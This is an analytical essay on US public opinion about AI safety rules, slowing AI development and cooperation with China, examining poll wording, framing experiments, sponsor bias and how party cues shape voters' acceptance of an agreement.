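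Other polls from the same month found no change in opinion, even though the leaders of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected one, saying it would give China an advantage. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% said they prioritized safety in AI and 12% said innovation. Among Republicans, the split was 73% to 18%. Quinnipiac's 86% came two weeks later.

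The wording explains more. The polls differ in the price they attach to caution.

| Poll | Stated price of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | None | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | None, but the other option is staying ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% rules, 9% speed |
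| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for standards, 9% against |
| Swartz, for Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, on Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down and possibly falling behind | Split |

Mentioning China does not seem to be enough to divide people, since eight in ten still favoured care when Fox News mentioned it. But respondents to that poll could choose care while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway. In Politico's poll, choosing care meant accepting that the country might fall behind. Gallup and Quinnipiac also mentioned a drawback, slower development, but did not say whether it would let China catch up.

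Change Research's result is harder to explain, because its question did say that China might take the lead. This may be because it asked about rules, whereas Politico asked about slowing down. A rule against unsafe products can protect Americans whichever country leads in AI, so respondents may want one even if it means losing the lead. A slowdown offers less obvious protection if another country carries on. The argument over a slowdown was also much more public by September, and some of Trump's voters may have answered by taking his side. The two results may also be close, since a pollster could fairly call 52% support for caution a majority and 47% a split.

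Politico's question is probably the more useful guide for a president deciding whether to slow down. An opponent would say that the policy lets China win, not that it is a safety rule that might take a little longer, and Politico's question comes closer to that attack. The AI Policy Institute found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, even when the question didn't mention China.

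### Wanting both at once

Swartz concludes that voters want to protect both America's lead and their own safety, and choose safety when they have to pick. Large majorities for each goal do not by themselves show that the same people hold both wishes. But Gallup's figures are high enough to show that many do. If 80% want safety rules even at the cost of speed, and 79% consider it important to be more advanced than other countries, then the share who want both is at least

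80 + 79 − 100 = 59%

That is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups, which would occur only if everyone who rejected one goal accepted the other. The true figure is probably higher.

RAND's survey has a similar result for moderate views. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports further questions from the same survey, in which 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Since 72% gave American leadership a 6 or more, at least 50% must have rated both that highly. But the groups with the strongest views might not overlap at all, since only 48% gave monitoring a 10 and only 37% gave leadership a 10. Most Americans may therefore want both safety and leadership, while the people who care most about each, and are most likely to vote on it, may be different people.

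Wanting both AI safety and a lead over China is consistent unless safety requires giving up the lead. Voters can also want to slow China down while regulating at home. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, majorities supported limiting China's AI development and setting stricter rules for American companies. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

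An agreement with China could appeal to people who want safer AI and also want to hold China back, because it would do both. Voters would accept it most readily if the United States kept its lead. But if Salib is right that China will refuse permanent second place, a mutual slowdown would eventually force voters to choose between safety and the US lead, and Politico's result suggests that many would then object.

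### Working with other countries

When Gallup asked how the United States should develop its AI technology, 42% of respondents wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% alone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

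In total, 61% wanted some form of cooperation. But the question was about building AI with friendly countries, which is compatible with trying to beat China.

Sargent and colleagues came closer to the question of shared control. In March and April 2025, they asked RAND's 2,000 respondents whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above." The most popular answer was "none of the above," which suggests many people had no settled view. Among those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

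Sargent and colleagues also estimated how the odds of choosing each option instead of "none of the above" varied with concern about Chinese leadership, rated from 0 to 10. Their model controlled for age, sex, income, and views on monitoring and American leadership. Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.135), so the odds were nearly four times as high for someone with maximum concern as for someone with none.

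The odds roughly tripled for private firms and fell slightly for a multinational partnership, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. People more worried about China thus trusted American institutions more, but did not clearly trust international ones less. People who put more weight on monitoring or on American leadership were much more likely to choose the multinational partnership. This is further evidence that people can want America to lead and also want it to cooperate.

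However, "multinational partnership" is vague. Some respondents may have pictured the United States and Europe, and others the United Nations. The survey had no question about whether they would still trust the partnership if China belonged to it.

The clearest support for a binding agreement is for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% of 1,202 adults wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, which would also create an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was 75% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats, and 71% in the most Republican states.

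This programme at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking for their view. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. So support for a treaty can hold up after people hear at least one version of the argument that rivals will gain from it. But respondents heard both sides equally, which voters in a campaign seldom do, and support had fallen from 81% in 2024. A ban on one kind of weapon also gives up much less than a limit on AI in general. And the question described a treaty among nations, without asking respondents to consider an American president signing it with Xi.

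### China as the partner

None of the questions above names China as a partner in an AI agreement. YouGov came closer in May 2026, when it asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. 10% said they should, 53% said they should not, and 36% weren't sure. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI that same month.

Hostility to China explains only part of the low figure. When YouGov asked the same people about sharing medical research with Chinese companies, 39% were in favour. The wording was otherwise the same, so the 29-point gap must come largely from how people see AI. They may think medical research helps everyone, while AI research helps whichever country has it.

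Still, the 10% figure doesn't measure support for an AI agreement. Sharing research gives the other side something of value, whereas a mutual limit restricts both sides. Someone who wants to keep American research secret because Chinese AI seems dangerous might support a limit on both countries for the same reason. The poll is more relevant to agreements that would require companies to reveal how their models work, such as shared testing or inspections. A hotline would reveal much less, and a president who wanted public support for one should explain that it gives away no American technology.

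The 36% who weren't sure and the large number who chose "none of the above" in RAND's survey suggest that many Americans have not yet formed an opinion that an agreement could go against. Both supporters and opponents could still persuade them.

### Views of China in general

Americans have become friendlier towards China, though most are still wary. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, surveyed Americans from 10 to 21 July 2026. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of its power. The average rating of China, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2026.

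Republicans were divided over whether to cooperate with China or limit its power. Among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, 63% wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans wanted cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans in the survey, so a little over half of all Republicans favoured limits. Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives supported cooperation. These figures suggest that a Democratic president could sign an agreement with China without offending most Democratic voters, while a Republican president would have to persuade many of the party's most loyal supporters.

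Other polls also find Americans wary of China but not outright hostile. AP-NORC (2026) asked 544 adults in February to describe China's relationship with the United States. Five percent called China a close ally and 18% friendly, while 44% said it was neither friendly nor an enemy. In YouGov's poll, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. Respondents were almost evenly divided over whether it was more important to take a strong stand on Taiwan (34%) or to maintain good relations with China (36%).

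For *Disfavored Nation* (2026), American Compass, a conservative policy group that has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in early May. Respondents saw China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner. Yet 59% of them, and 82% of those in Generation Z (the youngest adults), said the opening and integration of the two countries' markets over the past 25 years had been mostly positive.

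Other polls also show age differences. *Poll shows US youth favor China engagement, reject restrictive policies* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that most younger Americans did not see China as a critical threat and favoured engagement. It draws on a survey that the Chicago Council, the broadcaster NPR and the polling firm Ipsos ran from 13 to 15 March 2026, and on the Council's 2025 survey. State media have an interest in choosing such findings, but these agree with the findings of American Compass, which has opposite politics.

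However, support for closer relations with China often does not extend to cooperation on AI. In YouGov's poll, more than three times as many people wanted closer relations with China as wanted to share AI research with its companies. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that this worry comes from views of China in general rather than from views of AI. If so, teaching people about the dangers of AI might do little to reassure those who oppose an agreement because they distrust Beijing.

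### A slower pace at home and a deal with Beijing

People who tell Gallup or Quinnipiac that they would accept slower AI development have agreed to let the American government regulate American companies. Congress could pass those rules without negotiating with China, and could change them later if they did too much harm. An agreement with China would be harder to undo, and its benefits would depend on what China did.

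Support for a deal could be lower than support for slowing down at home, because some people who accept domestic rules would not trust China to keep its side. It could also be higher, because people who oppose a slowdown for fear that China would catch up might accept one that bound China as well.

A poll about a domestic AI slowdown can't establish whether voters would support a mutual slowdown with China. Suppose that 48 out of 100 voters would accept a slowdown at home, 48 would reject it, and 4 are unsure, much like the split that Politico found. If the president proposed a mutual slowdown instead, 10 of those who accepted the domestic version might oppose the deal because they distrust China, while 20 of those who rejected it might support the deal because China must slow down too. Support would then be 48 − 10 + 20 = 58. But if 20 switched to opposing it and only 8 switched to supporting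 it, support would be 48 − 20 + 8 = 36.

The two policies also divide people differently. Opponents of all regulation of AI companies might welcome a hotline, which would not slow anyone down, while supporters of strict domestic rules might oppose inspections that let Chinese officials into American laboratories. To learn how either group would react, a pollster would have to describe the agreement, name China as the other party, and say what each country must do. Ideally, the pollster would also ask a separate sample about the same limits as a purely domestic policy.

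Even a poll like that would leave out the president. The closest evidence is how people rate Trump, who has cited China as a reason not to slow down on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Competing with China has therefore not made his AI policy popular overall, but the poll doesn't show that an agreement would, because many people who disapprove of Trump on AI disapprove of him on everything, and others may be thinking of jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but these need not involve China, and a preference on one issue may change few votes.

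Republican voters may be the better test, since a Republican president has the most to lose among them. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure.

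## How question wording and arguments change the answers

Pollsters who mentioned different downsides of caution got different answers, but they also polled different people in different months. To measure the effect of presentation alone, a researcher has to keep the policy the same and change only the words around it. Political scientists use the term "framing" for presenting one policy with different emphasis, for example as a race to win or as a shared danger. In the AI surveys that come closest to isolating this effect, the change in support ranged from almost nothing to 42 percentage points.

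### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early experiment that YouGov ran with 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All respondents read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and similar systems. A quarter read nothing more, and the others also read one of three short messages.

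The nationalist message was that the United States should invest far more to stay ahead, and it included a quote from a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The war-risk message was that both countries might rush to use military AI they could not control, and it included a quote from Elon Musk calling AI competition the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" message repeated this warning word for word but ended with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking that researchers could still create AI for the good of the world.

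Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards.

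| Message | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter on the same experiment from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that support dropped by 27%, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and gave people without an opinion the overall average. Scored that way, the published answers average about 0.614 without a message and 0.446 after the war-risk message, a 27% drop. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, while the share who disagreed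 rose from 14% to 20%.

Even this effect may be partly luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26, treating the comparisons as independent). Oddly, the same warning had no effect when Hawking's words followed it instead of Musk's. Perhaps people reacted to the mention of a world war, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the warning.

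The experiment also can't show how the idea of a race affects opinion, because all four groups read that one was under way. It compares different ways of talking about that race.

The levels of support may be more useful than the changes, because this survey is one of the few to ask Americans directly about cooperating with China on AI despite a stated downside. Among respondents who saw no extra message, about half agreed and only 16% disagreed. However, the answers are eight years old, from before most people had used a chatbot.

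Answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who wanted more military investment were nearly as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people don't see the two as alternatives, and that a more effective message would explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely. But some people agree with almost any statement a pollster shows them. Their agreement with both statements would hide some of the conflict that other respondents saw between the two goals.

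### The prospect of China taking the lead

An older poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then had the same people consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33% and support for limits fell to 50%, which cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

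This is probably close to the largest effect that one mention of China can have. Respondents heard no counterargument, and they had to reconsider within minutes, when they may have guessed that the pollster expected them to change their minds. The poll also had no comparison group that heard a different argument or no argument. Even so, only 33% ended up choosing rapid development. In the same poll, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, so at least 10% of respondents held that view and still did not choose to go faster.

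Mentioning foreign competition sways people less when the question also gives the opposing argument. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked two similar questions about reviewing advanced AI models before release. One began with officials who wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors, the other with officials who worried about red tape. Both also gave the case for review. Respondents favored review by 69% to 19% in the first and by 68% to 20% in the second, so foreign competition was no more persuasive than red tape. But neither question included a statement that the country would actually fall behind, which seems to be what lowers support.

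The effect may also be small because people had heard about the race many times by 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a story about a race with China came to shape American policy. Experiments on familiar arguments tend to understate their influence, because the people who read no message in the experiment have already heard the arguments elsewhere.

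Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested real quotations without naming the speakers. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans included a statement by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, that the country must do everything it can "to help our companies win." Thirty-five percent of voters agreed, 21% disagreed, and 44% did neither. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. Most voters therefore tolerate talk of winning without much enthusiasm. Naming Sacks might have changed the result, since people often judge an argument by who makes it.

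Competition seems to matter more when the question is about weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for lethal AI weapons increased when people learned that other countries were already developing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found something similar years earlier. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he told an audience that people's moral qualms went away once they heard America's adversaries were building such weapons.

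In the newer experiment, support rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies, so fear of a rival may not fully explain the increase. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once they hear that others are building it.

In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment had asked some people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Horowitz rejected the charge of bias. But people who accept a weapon on those assumptions do not necessarily believe them, and the same problem applies to many studies of this kind. For example, a question that begins "if China complies" measures support among people who have been asked to assume compliance, even if they doubt it.

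### What China would do in return

In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Naming the Party probably drew more distrust than "China" would have, but a majority would probably have expressed distrust with either wording.

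People who distrust China may still support an agreement with it. Someone who expects China to cheat might reject any deal, or might accept one with inspections, since inspections make a deal less dependent on trust. The poll had no question about inspections, so it is unclear how many of the 74% hold each view.

Researchers have tested the effects of mentioning enforcement or a rival's restraint much less than they have tested talk of a race. In the Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, 74% backed a treaty that included an international agency to enforce the ban. But everyone read about the agency, so the survey can't show how much support it added. In the experiments on weapons, news of a rival's weapons increased Americans' desire to compete, which suggests that news of a rival's restraint could reduce it. That effect might be weaker, however, because restraint is harder to believe in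 than a weapons programme.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) partly tests what happens to support for cooperation when China does nothing in return. The survey asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and the question included an argument from each side. Supporters thought that coordinating with allies would make standards more effective. Opponents thought that agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Overall, 55% of respondents were in favour and 26% against. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% against.

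A majority supported shared standards after reading that China might stay outside them. If China joined, opponents could no longer argue that the standards were pointless without it, but they could argue that the deal was naive because China would cheat. It isn't clear which argument would lose a president more support.

An experiment could separate these reactions by describing the same limit on American AI in three ways: the United States adopts it alone, China promises to adopt it too, or China promises and inspectors check. Comparing the first two versions would show how much reciprocity matters to people, and comparing the last two would show how much verification matters. Because three-quarters of people distrust China's word, most of the gain in support might come only when inspectors are added. A fourth version, in which inspectors could visit only half of China's data centres, would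 show whether people respond to the quality of inspections or just to the mention of them.

### A ban at 63% and at 21%

The largest shift in any of these surveys came from changing the alternative offered to respondents. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters two questions about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe, and described the ban almost identically in both. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation of AI systems at all, but only 21% did when it was mandatory safety and security standards.

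About a fifth of voters preferred a ban to mandatory standards, and about three-fifths preferred it to having no rules. Some of the remaining two-fifths may have been unsure rather than opposed. Neither figure is the true level of support for a ban, because people who want strict rules will consistently choose a ban over no rules and mandatory standards over a ban.

Support for a ban on building local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no rules for their AI, and 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections.

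The Institute's main test of wording is hard to interpret because its eight questions describe different policies. The Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the questions, and that oversight won by a wide margin in all of them. The lowest figure was for letting government experts test models for dangers to national security. The highest was for mandatory standards, when the alternative was to hold only the users of AI responsible for illegal activity. Part of the 19-point range therefore comes from the policies and part from the alternatives, and wording may explain only a little of it. All eight questions also concern American rules for American companies, not cooperation with rivals.

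Republicans change sides on international coordination depending on the alternative they are offered. They supported shared standards in the Institute's survey, where they could only be for or against. In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Six in ten Republicans chose independence and six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while voters overall split 51% to 49%. The questions also differ because Fox News mentioned neither allies nor safety standards. But "act independently" is an attractive phrase, and it lets people reject coordination without rejecting safety.

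### Statements that are easy to agree with

Some questions are worded in a way that encourages agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The temporary ban is a similar policy, but it got 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The survey statement included no opposing argument or rival policy, and it didn't mention making anything illegal.

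Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the habit of agreeing with whatever a statement asserts. It is strongest when people know little about a subject or want to finish quickly. One remedy is to give half of the respondents the opposite statement. If 82% of one half agree that companies should wait and 40% of the other half agree that companies should not have to wait, some people would agree with either statement. Without the reversed version, researchers can't tell how many of the 82% would hold the same view if the statement were reversed.

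People also look for hints about which answer the pollster wants. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked a reworded version of a YouGov question about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. From its sample of 2,444 adults, it estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in support.

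Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the gap of 7 to 10 points. This is open to some doubt, because YouGov also tried a version with a short opposing statement and still found 60% in support. The organizations also used different samples, which alone can change a result. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% were in favour. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question three months earlier and found 55%. Two pollsters can therefore differ by 15 points even when the wording barely changes, so a difference of 10 doesn't prove that the wording mattered.

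Many respondents may have had no opinion on these questions before they were asked. Rethink Priorities worried that its respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot. Horowitz notes in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that people with unformed opinions give unstable answers to open-ended questions.

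People may have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI. One 2025 poll found Americans almost evenly divided on whether the benefits of AI outweigh its costs, while another found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that such results depend on what people take "AI" to mean. One voter could understand an agreement to limit "advanced AI" as a weapons treaty, while another could understand it as a restriction on homework helpers.

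Opinions that people make up on the spot when surveyed can still be useful to a politician because they show how people react when they first hear of a policy. Most voters will first hear of an AI agreement on the day a president announces it. But these opinions are poor evidence of how the same people will feel after a month of advertising.

### Who pays for the poll

Many polls on AI come from groups that want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute advocates a more cautious approach to AI, and some of its earlier questions favoured that approach. In a 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the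 United States, so even a voter who cared only about beating America's enemies had a good reason to choose it.

The 2026 survey is fairer, because many of its questions include the strongest objection to each option and the Institute published every question. The Institute also defends its methods by noting that YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word in 2023 and got similar results. This shows that the Institute reached a reasonable sample, but not that its questions were neutral, since YouGov would have repeated any slant in the wording.

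A sponsor can also get a useful headline by comparing answers to separate questions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants AI companies to respect copyright. More people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But a voter can want all of these, and separate questions don't measure what people would give up. An organization that favoured racing could get the opposite headline from a question in the AI Policy Institute's own survey that didn't offer safety as an option. In that question, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate.

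Sponsorship doesn't always inflate a result. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on its development until someone proves it safe. Verasight, a polling firm with no stake in the answer, found slightly more support. In its survey of 1,509 adults, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place. However, Verasight's question was one-sided, because it began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea and didn't mention the experts who opposed it.

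Complaints from respondents do not settle whether a survey is fair either. Toscano and Stone's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. They defend their neutrality by noting that several respondents accused the survey of favouring the AI industry. But people with strong views often see balanced questions as hostile, so these complaints may reflect the respondents' own views more than any bias in the questions.

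Poll results are most credible when they go against what the sponsor hoped to show. America's New Majority Project presented its poll as evidence that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, but it also reported that rapid AI development was unpopular.

### Hearing both sides

In a real dispute over an AI agreement, voters would hear from both sides. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation imitates this by showing respondents opposing arguments, which experts from each side review. Every argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons convinced at least 60% of respondents, and every argument in favour convinced at least 74%, so at least 34% (60 + 74 − 100) must have found both arguments in any opposing pair convincing.

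People can therefore accept that a treaty might give America's enemies an advantage and still want it. A campaign testing attacks on an AI deal might find that 64% of voters think its advertisement makes a good point, and conclude that the deal will fail, when many of those voters think the other side's argument is better.

The Maryland researchers asked for people's views only after showing them the arguments, so their survey can't show how far the arguments moved opinion. It does suggest that opinion can change as much over time as it does under some frames. Support for the treaty fell by 7 points between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, while support for making AI programs pass a government test fell by only 2 points and support for government audits rose by 1. Support for an international commitment may be more sensitive to events than support for domestic rules, though one decline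 is weak evidence for that.

Hearing both sides lowers support for caution but usually doesn't reverse it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, statements presented without a counterargument got 82% to 86% support. Support was 59% to 71% on the three questions that gave both sides of a single proposal for safety tests or reviews. The policies differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but support for an AI agreement will probably fall at least ten points below its level in a one-sided poll once opponents make their case.

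Real campaigns are also less balanced than the Maryland survey. One side may have more money, and voters may hear its message far more often than the reply. On the other hand, people can ignore an advertisement more easily than a paragraph in a survey.

Almost all of this evidence concerns support for policies. Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring votes by asking people how a candidate's position would affect their choice in the 2026 elections, randomly varying the candidate's party and position. Candidates gained support when they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. None of the positions involved China, and Toscano and Stone advise skepticism about what people say about switching their vote. Another reason for caution is that few voters prioritize AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters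 thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### What holds and what moves

The preference for some safety rules over none is the most stable part of American opinion on AI. It held when polls reminded people of foreign competition or raised objections about red tape, and it appeared in polls whose sponsors had opposite aims. Even after people considered China taking the lead and heard no counterargument, only a third supported the fastest possible development. Distrust of China's promises also looks stable, although fewer polls have measured it.

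Opinion is much less firm on how strict the rules should be, whether safety is worth falling behind for, and whether to act with other countries. People in a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also favoured international rules over national ones, most clearly for military AI, so that preference is not just an effect of one question. But Americans are split between coordination and independence, which shows that a comfortable majority can disappear quickly.

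An agreement with China depends on all three of these less firmly held opinions. A president would want voters to compare the agreement with an uncontrolled AI race, which few of them like. A clever opponent would offer the same safety rules without a deal with China, to compete for the voters who want AI to be safe.

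## How parties and leaders shape what voters accept

Most voters would first hear of an AI agreement from politicians who had already taken a side. Voters can treat those positions as elite cues, which are signals from a politician, party or expert that people use to form an opinion. Cues save effort, because someone who knows nothing about testing AI models can still notice that a trusted senator supports the agreement.

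In the standard account, by the political scientist John Zaller, support for a government's policy rises among well-informed people when leaders of both parties back it. When leaders disagree, people tend to follow those who share their leanings. How much voters punish a leader for cooperating with a rival would then depend heavily on whether the opposing political party attacked the deal.

### When cues change minds

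Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested when elite cues work by running nine survey experiments on the same group of about 2,000 Americans in 2012. The experiments covered foreign policy issues such as China's currency, climate change, air strikes on Iran and the International Criminal Court. For each issue, a control group read only a basic description. Three other groups also read the same statement of what many experts thought, attributed to experts in general for one group, Democratic experts for another and Republican experts for the third.

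At least one version of the message changed opinion on every issue, but the most effective messenger depended on what people already thought. When many people disagreed with the experts or had no opinion, and the parties were close together, every messenger, including experts from the opposing party, persuaded people. When the parties were already far apart, people resisted neutral experts and listened only to their own side, so the message drove the parties further apart. When most people already agreed with the experts, messengers had little room to change opinion further.

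AI policies differ in the same two respects. Support for domestic safety standards is already so high that endorsements can add little. In the Fox News poll, Democrats and Republicans leaned opposite ways on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, so scientists would probably persuade fewer people on that question than politicians from each party would. Endorsements from anyone might still change opinions about an agreement with China on testing, since many Americans seem to have no settled view of it.

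Party positions on an AI agreement could change quickly. Guisinger and Saunders note that cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on greenhouse gas emissions, began as a Republican idea with wide support, but later drew support mainly from Democratic politicians. A president who wanted an AI agreement would therefore do well to recruit supporters from both parties before announcing it.

Their results may not fully carry over. They chose issues on which experts from both parties agreed at least partly, whereas experts openly disagree about slowing AI down. They also left out about 250 people who leaned towards neither party, and such people can decide a close election.

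Friends and neighbours also shape what voters accept. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes five experiments with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016, and argues that peers can strengthen or weaken a message from distant leaders. Americans trust each other more than they trust the government, so a president's endorsement of an AI deal with a rival might achieve little among people whose friends all think the deal is a mistake.

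### Why a hawk can sign more cheaply

President Richard Nixon had built his career on fighting communism when he opened relations with Communist China in the early 1970s. The policy was popular at home and led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The idea is that hawkish leaders lose less political support than dovish ones when they make peace.

Voters can learn something about a deal from who signs it. Suppose that out of 100 possible deals with a rival, 50 are good for the country and 50 are bad. A dove signs all 50 good deals and 40 of the bad ones, so 56% of the dove's deals are good. A hawk signs 30 of the good deals and 5 of the bad ones, so 86% of the hawk's deals are good. A voter who knows nothing about the terms therefore has good reason to trust the hawk's deal more.

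Signing an agreement also changes how voters see the leader. It makes a hawk look more moderate than they had thought, but it may confirm their fear that a dove would sign anything.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found support for both explanations in a series of experiments. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one in which 1,200 Americans read in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards, who faced very tense relations with China in 2027. The stories randomly varied his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. In half of them he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and in the other half he kept things as they were.

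Compared with keeping things as they were, withdrawing raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and chance could shift that advantage by about 11 points either way. The advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

This experiment comes closest to measuring how much voters punish presidents for cooperating with China, and both presidents drew more disapproval when they cooperated. But President Richards withdrew before China had given anything in return, whereas an AI agreement could bind both countries from the start. Some of the extra disapproval may also have come from people who would otherwise have had no opinion, so approval could have fallen by less than disapproval rose.

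Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove significantly more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove still lost approval. A dovish president might therefore lose approval over an AI agreement even if China kept to it.

The experiment varied party and reputation separately, so a Democrat with a long record of confronting China could have the advantage too. The incentives seem to be reversed in Congress, where Trager and Vavreck found that politicians gain by acting according to their party's type, whereas presidents gain by acting against it. Republican senators could therefore gain by attacking an agreement that a Republican president had good reason to sign.

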